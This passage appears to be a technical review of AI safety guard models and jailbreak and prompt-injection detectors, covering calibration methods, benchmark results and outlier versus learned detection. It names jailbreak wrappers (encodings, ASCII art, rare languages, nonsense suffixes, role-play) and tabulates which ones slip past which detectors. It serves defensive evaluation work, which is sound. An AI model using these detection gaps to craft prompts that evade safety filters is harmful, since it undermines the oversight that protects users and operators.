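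Scaling does change which prompts other fixed cutoffs flag. A filter that blocks prompts above 0.90 would block the first prompt before scaling but allow it afterwards. This matters to an operator who sets the cutoff by weighing false alarms against missed attacks. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed attack, flagging is worthwhile only when p(unsafe) exceeds 0.90. That rule works only if the probabilities are accurate for live traffic, where attacks are usually much rarer than in a benchmark.

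Liu and colleagues chose T using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming wording, and applied that value to the other benchmarks. This made little difference on prompts, where WildGuard's average ECE fell from 14.4% to 14.0% and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. Choosing T on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better, reducing Llama Guard 3's ECE on WildGuardMix from 20.5% to 16.4%.

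Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It gives the guard a blank prompt, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one verdict as bias. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. The method divides a prompt's unsafe and safe probabilities by those of the blank prompt, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a prompt with a p(unsafe) of 0.20, the division gives 0.20/0.095 = 2.11 for unsafe and 0.80/0.905 = 0.88 for safe, so the new p(unsafe) is 2.11/2.99, or about 0.70.

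This amounts to adding a constant to d, so again the ranking doesn't change. But verdicts at the 0.5 cutoff do change, and Llama Guard 3 would now flag every prompt with an original score above 0.095. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so its cutoff falls even further, to an original score of 0.005.

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works well for prompts, and it lowered the average ECE of every guard except WildGuard. However, two of their seven ordinary benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, and a guard that flagged everything with complete confidence would have an ECE of zero on those. Contextual calibration reduced WildGuard's ECE to 0.1% and 0.2% on these two benchmarks, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of prompts are safe. Llama Guard 3 also improved on both all-harmful benchmarks, but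 its ECE rose from 14.5% to 21.7% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which 87% are safe. Live traffic is more like ToxicChat than the all-harmful benchmarks, so an operator who used this method could easily make a guard's calibration worse.

### Calibration of newer guards

Newer guards are not consistently better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven datasets of prompts and responses. The table shows five of the guards. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks harmful text above harmless text. The last column covers PHTest, a set of prompts that contain alarming words but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

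| Guard | ECE | AUPRC | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.873 | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.841 | 7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.927 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.941 | 20% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.927 | 12% |

Qwen3Guard ranks inputs best of the five but has the worst calibration, so it may suit an operator who sets thresholds on a calibration set better than one who relies on its probabilities. These figures are not comparable with those from the earlier study by Liu and colleagues. Both groups tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, but its ECE was 7.7% here and 14.5% in the earlier study.

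Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which directly estimates the likelihood ratio described in the first section. It masks parts of the prompt and measures how well a language model reconstructs them, once when told the prompt is unsafe and once when told it is safe.

Lek and colleagues argue that a guard trained to predict one verdict token can rely on a few telltale words, whereas reconstruction makes the model's output depend on the whole text. When they made the same model predict the verdict directly, its average AUPRC across five datasets fell from 0.916 to 0.889. They did not report ECE for this version, so some of LLaDA-Guard's good calibration may come from the underlying model.

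Good calibration on one dataset may not carry over to another. The smaller Granite Guardian model in this comparison had an ECE of 18% on BeaverTails and 65% on PHTest. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) calls the Granite models relatively well calibrated based on BeaverTails alone. It also reports that training for robustness to changes of wording cut the Llama Guard models' ECE by 35–40%, though Llama Guard 3 8B's ECE was still about 23%.

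*UniGuard* (2026) calibrates the guard's confidence during training. Its training data present the same case in several formats, and the guard learns to match its confidence in one format to the average probability that it gives the correct label in the others. The loss penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

Na's own guard computes a score in a single pass without written reasoning. It had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Na also tested referring the half of cases with the lowest confidence to another check. The error rate on the remaining half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases.

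### Current operating points

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 detectors from 17 developers. Some were specialised guards, and others were general-purpose models prompted to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign.

Their test of ordinary harmful requests had 1,100 harmful and 300 benign prompts. For jailbreaks, they took 620 harmful and 100 benign requests and wrapped them using 13 techniques, including role-play, encodings and fake policy files. They also used three other jailbreak datasets, and tested prompt injection on two public datasets. An early run showed that a detector can easily pick up on a prompt's source. A small Mistral model caught 97% of harmful requests, some of which another Mistral model had written. After the researchers paraphrased the machine-written requests, it caught 94%, while other detectors' scores hardly changed.

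| Task | Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| | gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| | PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |
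| | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 2.6% |

Qwen3Guard labels each prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial prompts as harmful, while loose mode does not and catches only 82.3% of harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues measured a 0.0% false-positive rate in strict mode, but this is optimistic because they left out borderline prompts. Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged 20% of the harmless prompts in PHTest.

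The jailbreak results depend on a labelling choice. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as benign because they want to measure detection of harmful intent. All five dedicated detectors flagged more than 25% of such prompts on average, but these averages give a lot of weight to a dataset whose 836 benign prompts all wrap the same sentence. Without it, two of the five, Meta's small Prompt Guard 2 models, would be below 25%. On the researchers' own wrapped prompts, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate was 53.6%, which is still far too high for a filter that refuses whatever it flags.

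### Form or intent

Results for individual techniques show what the detectors respond to. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts flagged, then the share of harmless prompts flagged.

| Wrapper | Lakera Guard | PIGuard | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, XML or similar structure | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 46% |
| Role-play and psychological pressure | 99% / 94% | 91% / 94% | 94% / 19% |
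| Encoding, such as Base64 | 75% / 58% | 80% / 79% | 91% / 0% |
| Letters drawn in ASCII art | 43% / 44% | 90% / 88% | 8% / 0% |
| Nonsense suffix | 92% / 8% | 49% / 44% | 95% / 0% |
| Rare language, such as Zulu | 83% / 20% | 17% / 8% | 87% / 1% |

Lakera Guard and PIGuard flagged every prompt with a JSON-like structure, so their flags didn't help separate harmful requests from harmless ones. PIGuard was almost as indiscriminate with encodings and ASCII art. Lakera Guard did respond to content in some cases, flagging 92% of harmful requests with a nonsense suffix but only 8% of harmless requests with one.

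The comparison between Lakera Guard and gpt-oss-120b depends on whether a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper counts as an attack. On the researchers' own wrapped prompts, Lakera Guard flagged 86% of harmful requests and 54% of harmless ones, while gpt-oss-120b flagged 83% and 7%. If all of these prompts counted as attacks, Lakera Guard would be the better detector, catching 81% compared with 73% for gpt-oss-120b, although it also flagged 20% of the ordinary benign prompts in the first test.

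Either label can be reasonable. An operator who wants to know when someone is probing the system's defences may want to flag a fake policy file even if it contains a request for a cake recipe. But an operator who refuses flagged prompts would then turn away people who use role-play or paste in structured data. The T3 tests on WildGuardMix used the opposite label from BELLS-O.

An outlier score responds to form because it has no information about harm. A classifier can also respond to form if nearly all the wrapped prompts in its training data are malicious. The wrapper then predicts the label, so learning to interpret the request inside would barely reduce the training error. Single words or short phrases can also sway a classifier's output. Liu and colleagues gave the original Llama Guard the one-word prompt "unsafe", and its probability of "safe" was 18%, compared with 76% for a blank prompt.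 Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to guards a few words at a time and found that many guards jumped to near-certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared.

The label for prompt injection depends more on the input's form, because the attack places instructions where they do not belong. This probably helps explain PIGuard's low false-positive rate on that task. The general-purpose models were at a disadvantage because Waibl and colleagues asked them about harm, and an injected instruction need not be harmful in itself.

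BELLS-O reports verdicts at fixed settings, so it does not show how much a different threshold would help. For jailbreaks, PIGuard was only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a harmful prompt as a harmless one. A stricter threshold would help only if harmful prompts tend to score higher than harmless ones in the same kind of jailbreak wrapper.

If the classifier flags harmless requests because they appear in jailbreak wrappers, the developer can retrain it with such prompts labelled as benign. The wrapper would then predict the label less well, so the classifier would have to use the request itself. An outlier score has no equivalent remedy, because adding the same prompts to its reference set would make the wrappers look typical and so make harmful requests inside them harder to detect.

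## Testing classifiers on datasets they were not trained on

A classifier that responds to the form of its training attacks can still score very well on test prompts from the same datasets. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a classifier reached 100% accuracy on a random tenth of the data, but 70% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When the researchers withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

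Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) applied a stricter test to *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, as well as ordinary instructions and business emails.

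### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's main probe is a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It computes

p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of 4,096 activations at the last token of the user's message. Training sets the weights w and the constant b.

An ordinary test mixes all the datasets, trains on most of the prompts and tests on the rest. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing removes a whole dataset, trains on the others and tests on the one removed, then repeats this for every dataset. Suppose there are three datasets: office emails, which are all benign; emails with hidden malicious instructions; and chat prompts, half of them ordinary questions and half role-play jailbreaks. In an ordinary test, the classifier trains on examples of every kind. Leaving out one dataset at a time produces three classifiers, each with a gap in its training:

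| Dataset left out | What the training data suggest | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Office emails | Emails are malicious | Flags ordinary emails |
| Emails with hidden instructions | Emails are benign | Misses the hidden instructions |
| Chat prompts | Malicious prompts are emails with hidden instructions | Misses role-play jailbreaks |

Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 rounds of training and testing.

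### Results on unfamiliar datasets

AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models:

| Model | Ordinary test | Leave-one-dataset-out | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama, a random benign prompt scored higher than a random malicious one 0.4% of the time in the ordinary test and 8.8% of the time in the stricter test.

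Six of the datasets have their own test sets, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on each dataset with and without training on it. The two accuracies were measured on different prompts from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Trained on this dataset | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and benign prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
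| Qualifire (jailbreaks and benign prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails, all benign) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and benign prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (attacks and benign prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

For Enron, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

Detection rates also varied widely among the attack datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench, although both consist of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, which hides the attack in the output of a tool the model called. The same kind of probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of InjecAgent. The benchmark appears to contain no harmless tool conversations, so a probe that flagged every conversation with a tool call would score 100% on InjecAgent. These two results may therefore show only how each probe reacts to an unfamiliar format.

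Detection rates also depended on the token at which Fomin read the activations. Reading them at the end of the whole prompt instead of the end of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of prompt injections in emails.

The overall AUROC may understate how well a classifier would work for an operator. It pools scores from 17 classifiers, whose scales may differ, so malicious prompts scored by one classifier are compared with benign prompts scored by another. The benign prompts also come from datasets that the classifier scoring them was not trained on, whereas an operator can usually train on its own ordinary traffic.

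The test may be too easy, because similar attacks can remain in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, detection of harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar et al., 2025) left out one type of jailbreak at a time, and its classifier missed at most 8% of the omitted type. But three of the five types tell the model to act as if it had special privileges, so training on two of them probably helped the classifier detect the third. Nearly all the jailbreaks also came from a single collection.

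### Dataset shortcuts

A *dataset shortcut* is a feature that helps a classifier only because it reveals which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. T3's tests had a similar weakness, because most of them took safe and harmful prompts from different sources.

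To test how easily a probe could tell datasets apart, Fomin trained a classifier to name each prompt's source dataset. Using the same activations as the main probe, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Accuracy reached 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number represents one concept.

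Fomin then looked for individual shortcuts among these features by measuring how much of its weight each one keeps when a dataset is left out:

rⱼ = minimum over datasets i of ( wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ with all datasets )

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data and falls to 0.06 without one dataset, r is 0.03. Fomin counts features with r below 0.5 as shortcuts, which gives 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 22 on Gemma. On Llama, the count would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

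Some of these features may be legitimate. Mosscap accounts for more of the flagged features than any other dataset. It also supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks, so even a feature that correctly detected them would lose its weight if Mosscap were left out. Deleting all 14 flagged features on Llama changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the fall in performance.

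Fomin tried seven remedies, and none came close to closing the gap:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / √dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
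| Balance benign and malicious prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second remedy raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. This suggests that the directions that identify a dataset also carry information about harm, which may be why the problem is hard. Such an overlap is to be expected if some datasets contain only attacks, since being malicious is then part of what distinguishes them.

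### A classifier based on Mahalanobis distance

Fomin also compared logistic regression with a method based on Mahalanobis distance, using the same activations and the same left-out datasets. The method computes one mean for benign training prompts and another for malicious ones, then measures a new prompt's distance to each:

p(malicious) = exp(−d_malicious) / (exp(−d_malicious) + exp(−d_benign))

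It needs labels to compute the two means, so it is a learned classifier. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses the same two distances as an outlier score by taking the smaller one, much as RTV does. Two invented prompts show the difference:

| Distance to benign mean | Distance to malicious mean | p(malicious) | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.27 | 9 |

The classifier flags the first prompt because it is much closer to the malicious mean. An outlier score with a threshold of 5 flags the second, which is far from both.

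If both groups share one covariance matrix Σ, the classifier is also closely related to logistic regression. The difference between the squared distances is

d_benign² − d_malicious² = 2(μ_malicious − μ_benign)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

Logistic regression and the distance method both compute a weighted sum of the activations, as in Fomin's probe. Logistic regression chooses the weights that best predict the training labels, while the distance method calculates them from the means and covariance. Comparing the two therefore provides little evidence about outlier scores that use only safe prompts.

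At a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression classified 81.8% of prompts from left-out datasets correctly, and the distance method 76.0%. However, the distance method was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets, including all five benign ones. Its false-positive rate on those five was about 3.1%, compared with 6.8% for logistic regression, so its lower overall accuracy comes partly from flagging fewer prompts.

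### Comparison at equal false-positive rates

Fomin also adjusted the logistic-regression probe's threshold so that its false-positive rate matched those of other detectors. Prompt Guard 2 is a small Meta classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The last column is calculated from the distance method's accuracy on each dataset. Some entries are ranges because Fomin reports only overall accuracy for datasets that include a few benign prompts.

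| | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Probe | Distance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Harmful requests caught | 37% | 46% | 97% | 64% | 70% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 20% | 29% | 56% | 62–69% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 37% | 21% | 27% | 60% | 31–34% |
| Injections in tool results | – | 24% | – | 88% | 100% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 12% | 15% | 54% | 84% |

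At a false-positive rate of about 3%, the distance method beats logistic regression in every category except injections in emails, code and tables. Its overall accuracy is lower because those injections make up about half of the malicious prompts. An email with a hidden instruction is mostly an ordinary email, so its activations may lie close to the benign mean.

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, obtained a similar result. They trained on WildGuardMix and averaged F1 over eight benchmarks made up mostly of direct requests and jailbreaks. On Llama 8B, Mahalanobis distance at the last layer scored 86.3, compared with 82.1 and 84.5 for two other classifiers that use activations. Combining several layers raised the Mahalanobis score to 88.3. Euclidean distance at the last layer scored only 77.2, so the covariance matrix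 contributed a great deal.

The probe's lead over guard models depends on the limit on false positives. At a 3% limit, the probe beats Llama Guard on everything except harmful requests, the task Meta designed it for. At 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 catches more jailbreaks and injections than the probe, which contradicts the claim in Fomin's introduction that the probe leads on indirect attacks at matched rates. The guard models may have trained on some of these datasets, whereas the probe never trained on the dataset it was being tested on.

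Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction may be misleading. All of the password extraction prompts include the same system prompt about a secret password, and the benchmark has no harmless conversations with that system prompt. Prompt Guard 2 may be flagging the system prompt alone.

Fomin also asked Llama-3.1-8B itself to judge prompts. With one instruction, the model caught 11% of the injections in a smaller test and flagged 1.4% of benign prompts. When asked to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% of the injections and flagged 18.9% of benign prompts.

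*Looking Inside*, a post from Zenity Labs, the security company where Fomin works, concludes that the probe's false-positive rate is too high to use it alone and recommends making it one stage of a larger system.

### The best threshold changes between datasets

The threshold that gave the probe its highest F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. BIPIA consists of injections in emails, code and tables, and 95% of its prompts are malicious, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 0.98. Only 37% of Deepset's prompts are malicious, so its low threshold is better evidence that the probe gives unfamiliar attacks very low scores.

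An operator cannot tune a threshold on an attack dataset that does not exist yet. *Gate AI* (2026) therefore uses a single threshold for all 16 of its benchmarks, set to keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%. Benign prompts also vary, and a threshold that works on curated prompts can fail on real users' prompts, so Tehabsim and colleagues test on both.

### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

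*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* measures the share of attacks a classifier catches when it may flag only 1% of benign prompts. The study trained several classifiers on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset, then tested them on new prompts from the same sources and on three unfamiliar test sets. The second unfamiliar set uses benign prompts from NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks. The table gives detection rates averaged over three random splits of the training data.

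| Classifier | Familiar sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 28% | 11% | 23% | 4% |
| Embeddings with logistic regression | 51% | 19% | 1% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 55% | 44% | 11% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 74% | 34% | 35% | 10% |

DeBERTa did best on familiar prompts, but its detection rate fell by more than half on each unfamiliar set. Its AUROC on Qualifire was still 0.82, so an operator who looked only at AUROC would not know that DeBERTa catches just one attack in ten at this limit.

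These figures are uncertain. The familiar test set has only 40 benign prompts, so a 1% limit on false positives allows none. DeBERTa's detection rate on the NotInject test had a standard deviation of 19 points across the three splits. The study also chose each 1% threshold using the test set's own scores, which favours the classifiers.

The study also tested a ready-made prompt-injection classifier from ProtectAI. At a 1% limit, it caught none of the attacks in the NotInject test, but it did better on Qualifire than the study's own leading classifiers. In Fomin's tests, the same classifier caught every password-extraction prompt but only 8% of the injections in external content.

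### Prototypes and a classifier on the same encoder

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, compare distances with a classifier in a setting where both use the same embeddings. They first fine-tune an encoder on labelled prompts to minimise

log( 1 + Σ exp( λ(s_different − s_same) ) )

where s_same is the cosine similarity of two prompts with the same label, s_different is that of two prompts with different labels, and λ is a constant. The sum covers every combination of such pairs in a training batch. The loss is small when prompts with the same label are more alike than prompts with different labels.

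Their method, JDPI, then divides the harmful and benign prompts separately into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a *prototype*. A new prompt's score depends on its cosine distances to the nearest harmful prototype (d_h) and the nearest benign one (d_b):

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp((d_h − d_b) / T))

If d_h is 0.3, d_b is 0.5 and T is 0.1, the score is 0.88. JDPI is also a learned classifier, since its encoder and prototypes depend on labels. The comparison is with a logistic regression that uses the same embeddings and was trained on up to 36,000 additional labelled examples.

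Qiu and Li used four datasets and tested every transfer from one to another, 12 in all:

| Average | Logistic regression | JDPI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training dataset's own test set | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy on other datasets | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| AUROC on other datasets | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| False-positive rate on other datasets | 47% | 33% |
| Harmful prompts missed on other datasets | 17% | 26% |

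Both methods lost about 20 points of accuracy on datasets they were not trained on, so changing the dataset mattered much more than changing the method. JDPI wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed more harmful ones, and the two methods ranked prompts almost equally well as measured by AUROC.

JDPI's small advantage in accuracy comes mainly from one dataset, TomGibbs, whose attacks replace words according to a cipher. Logistic regression trained on TomGibbs flagged 72% to 91% of benign prompts in the other three datasets. Without the three transfers from TomGibbs, JDPI's average lead shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.2. In two of the remaining nine transfers, those between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, some prompts appear in both the training and test data.

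## An outlier detector and a linear probe at strict false-positive limits

The distance methods in the previous section learned from labels, as did the classifiers they were compared with. A cleaner comparison would build an outlier detector and a classifier from the same examples and train only the classifier to separate benign from malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues came close to this when they tested an outlier detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), and a linear probe, both built from the same 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The malicious prompts are harmful requests without jailbreaks, so every jailbreak in the test was new to both detectors.

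### How MTK ranks its anchors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, observe that a jailbreak joins a harmful request to text that makes the model comply. They therefore expect the prompt's activations to move between the neighbourhoods of harmful and benign prompts across the model's layers, while an ordinary prompt's activations stay among benign ones.

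The reference prompts are called *anchors*. The benign anchors are 300 prompts each from the instruction datasets Dolly and Alpaca, plus 200 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from OR-Bench. The malicious anchors are 600 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and 100 each from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

At each layer, MTK takes the new prompt's activations at the last token and sorts all 1,600 anchors by their distance from it. It then averages the ranks of the k nearest benign anchors, with k = 10 by default. Tehabsim and colleagues write this average as

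r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ mⱼ

where mⱼ is the number of malicious anchors that are closer to the prompt than its j-th nearest benign anchor. Here is an invented example with k = 3, where B is a benign anchor and M a malicious one:

| Layer | Anchors, nearest first | Ranks of the three nearest benign anchors | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B B B M M M | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 |
| 15 | M M B M B B | 3, 5, 6 | 4.7 |
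| 25 | B M B B M M | 1, 3, 4 | 2.7 |

The values of r for all layers form the prompt's *trajectory*. In this example, the prompt looks benign at layer 5, more malicious at layer 15 and mostly benign again at layer 25.

MTK is an outlier detector because it learns which patterns are normal from benign trajectories alone. But its features, like RTV's, depend on malicious examples. Without malicious anchors, every mⱼ would be 0 and r would be 5.5 for every prompt at every layer.

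### Isolation forests

MTK scores trajectories with an isolation forest, a standard outlier method from 2008. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) describes the algorithm, which builds many random trees. Each tree starts with a random subsample of the training examples, picks a feature at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random point between that feature's smallest and largest values. It cuts each part again in the same way until every example is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. An outlier has few neighbours, so it usually takes fewer cuts to isolate.

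Suppose five benign prompts have r values of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15 at some layer. The first cut falls at random between 6 and 15, so it has a two-thirds chance of landing between 9 and 15 and isolating the prompt at 15. Szalai and Horváth's formula for the average number of cuts needed to isolate a prompt with one feature gives 1.4 for the prompt at 15 and 3.4 for the one at 8.

The outlier score is

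s = 2^(−h/c)

c = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

where h is the average number of cuts across the trees and c is a typical number of cuts for a subsample of n examples. For n = 5, c is 2.57, so the prompt at 15 scores 0.69 and the one at 8 scores 0.40. MTK uses 500 trees and subsamples of 512 benign trajectories, for which c is 11.6.

All the cuts lie within the range of the training values. If the five prompts above were the training data, a new prompt with r = 40 would follow the same path through every tree as one with r = 15. The score therefore stops rising once a prompt is outside the benign range, and very different prompts can have the same score.

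MTK's results depend on which outlier method it uses. On three attack families against Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.938 with an isolation forest, 0.878 with a one-class SVM and 0.814 with a method based on principal components.

### The probe and the attacks

The linear probe is a logistic regression, like Fomin's, and takes its input from a single layer. Tehabsim and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation on the 1,600 anchors, then trained the probe on all of them. The probe learns to distinguish plainly harmful requests from benign ones, and the test measures whether this carries over to jailbreaks.

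The tests covered both detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and 12 attack families. All the attacks are published prompts that nobody had optimised against these detectors. Attackers who know which detector they face can craft prompts that evade it, whether it is an outlier detector or a learned classifier.

### A 5% limit on real users' prompts

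Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 curated instructions from Dolly. At those thresholds, both methods flagged more than twice that share of benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them, depending on the model, and the probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%.

Chance is unlikely to explain errors this large, even though a threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise. If Dolly and ToxicChat prompts came from the same distribution, the measured false-positive rate would exceed about 9% only one time in twenty. MTK had a lower false-positive rate when calibrated on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model also exceeded the 5% limit. Removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference.

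Part of the problem may be that MTK and the probe both use other Dolly prompts as benign anchors, which makes the Dolly calibration prompts look especially safe. This cannot be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity, which scores short runs of tokens and has no anchors, also flagged 12.2% to 17.4% of the ToxicChat prompts at its own Dolly threshold.

A threshold that is too low also inflates the detection rate. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 92.9% of the machine-made suffix attacks in the nanoGCG family on Llama-2, close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues reported. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught 42.9%. The probe's average detection rate fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

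Zhang and colleagues also report that MTK wrongly flagged only 2% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Since a quarter of MTK's benign anchors come from OR-Bench, the rate could be higher for alarming-sounding prompts from another source. When they added OR-Bench prompts to other detectors' training data, most of those detectors raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer attacks.

### Average detection at 1% and 5%

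For the main comparison, Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and measured false positives on 500 others. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught, averaged over the 12 families.

| Model | MTK, 1% limit | Probe, 1% limit | MTK, 5% limit | Probe, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 12.5% | 36.3% | 57.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 17.4% | 41.6% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
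| Mistral | 16.0% | 28.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 36.9% | 18.8% | 55.4% | 40.3% |

The probe leads at both limits on Llama-2, and MTK leads at both on Vicuna. On Llama-3 and Mistral, the probe leads at the 1% false-positive limit and MTK leads at the 5% limit, so the better choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

Relaxing the false-positive limit from 1% to 5% on Llama-3 raised MTK's detection rate by 57 points and the probe's by 27. The reason may be that a small share of benign prompts are more unusual than most jailbreaks. An outlier detector could then meet a 1% limit only with a threshold above those prompts' scores, so it would miss most attacks. A classifier can give an unusual prompt a low score if the prompt does not resemble a harmful request. This explanation does not fit the Vicuna results, where MTK did better than the probe even at 1%.

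Some of MTK's leads are smaller than they look, because the detectors did not meet the limits exactly and MTK sometimes flagged more benign test prompts than the probe. At the 5% limit on Mistral, MTK flagged 4.8% of them and the probe 2.8%. At the 1% limit on Vicuna, MTK flagged 2.0% and the probe 1.2%. The averages also weight every family equally, although one has 19 prompts and most have 500.

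Tehabsim and colleagues warn that their results are "not a ranking of detectors". They had to adapt the two other detectors in the comparison, GradSafe and HiddenDetect, for some or all of the models. The warning also makes sense for MTK and the probe, given the problems above.

No detector that uses a model's internal signals had an average detection rate above 41.6% at a 1% false-positive rate. If one prompt in a thousand were malicious, only about 4% of the prompts flagged by a detector with these rates would be malicious.

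### Detection by attack family

An average of 60% could mean that a detector catches 60% of every family, or that it catches nearly all of some families and almost none of others. MTK is closer to the second case. These are its detection rates at the 5% limit for six of the families:

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template plus suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
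| Zulu (translation) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved text) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack (split request) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a model) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| IJP (shared online) | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
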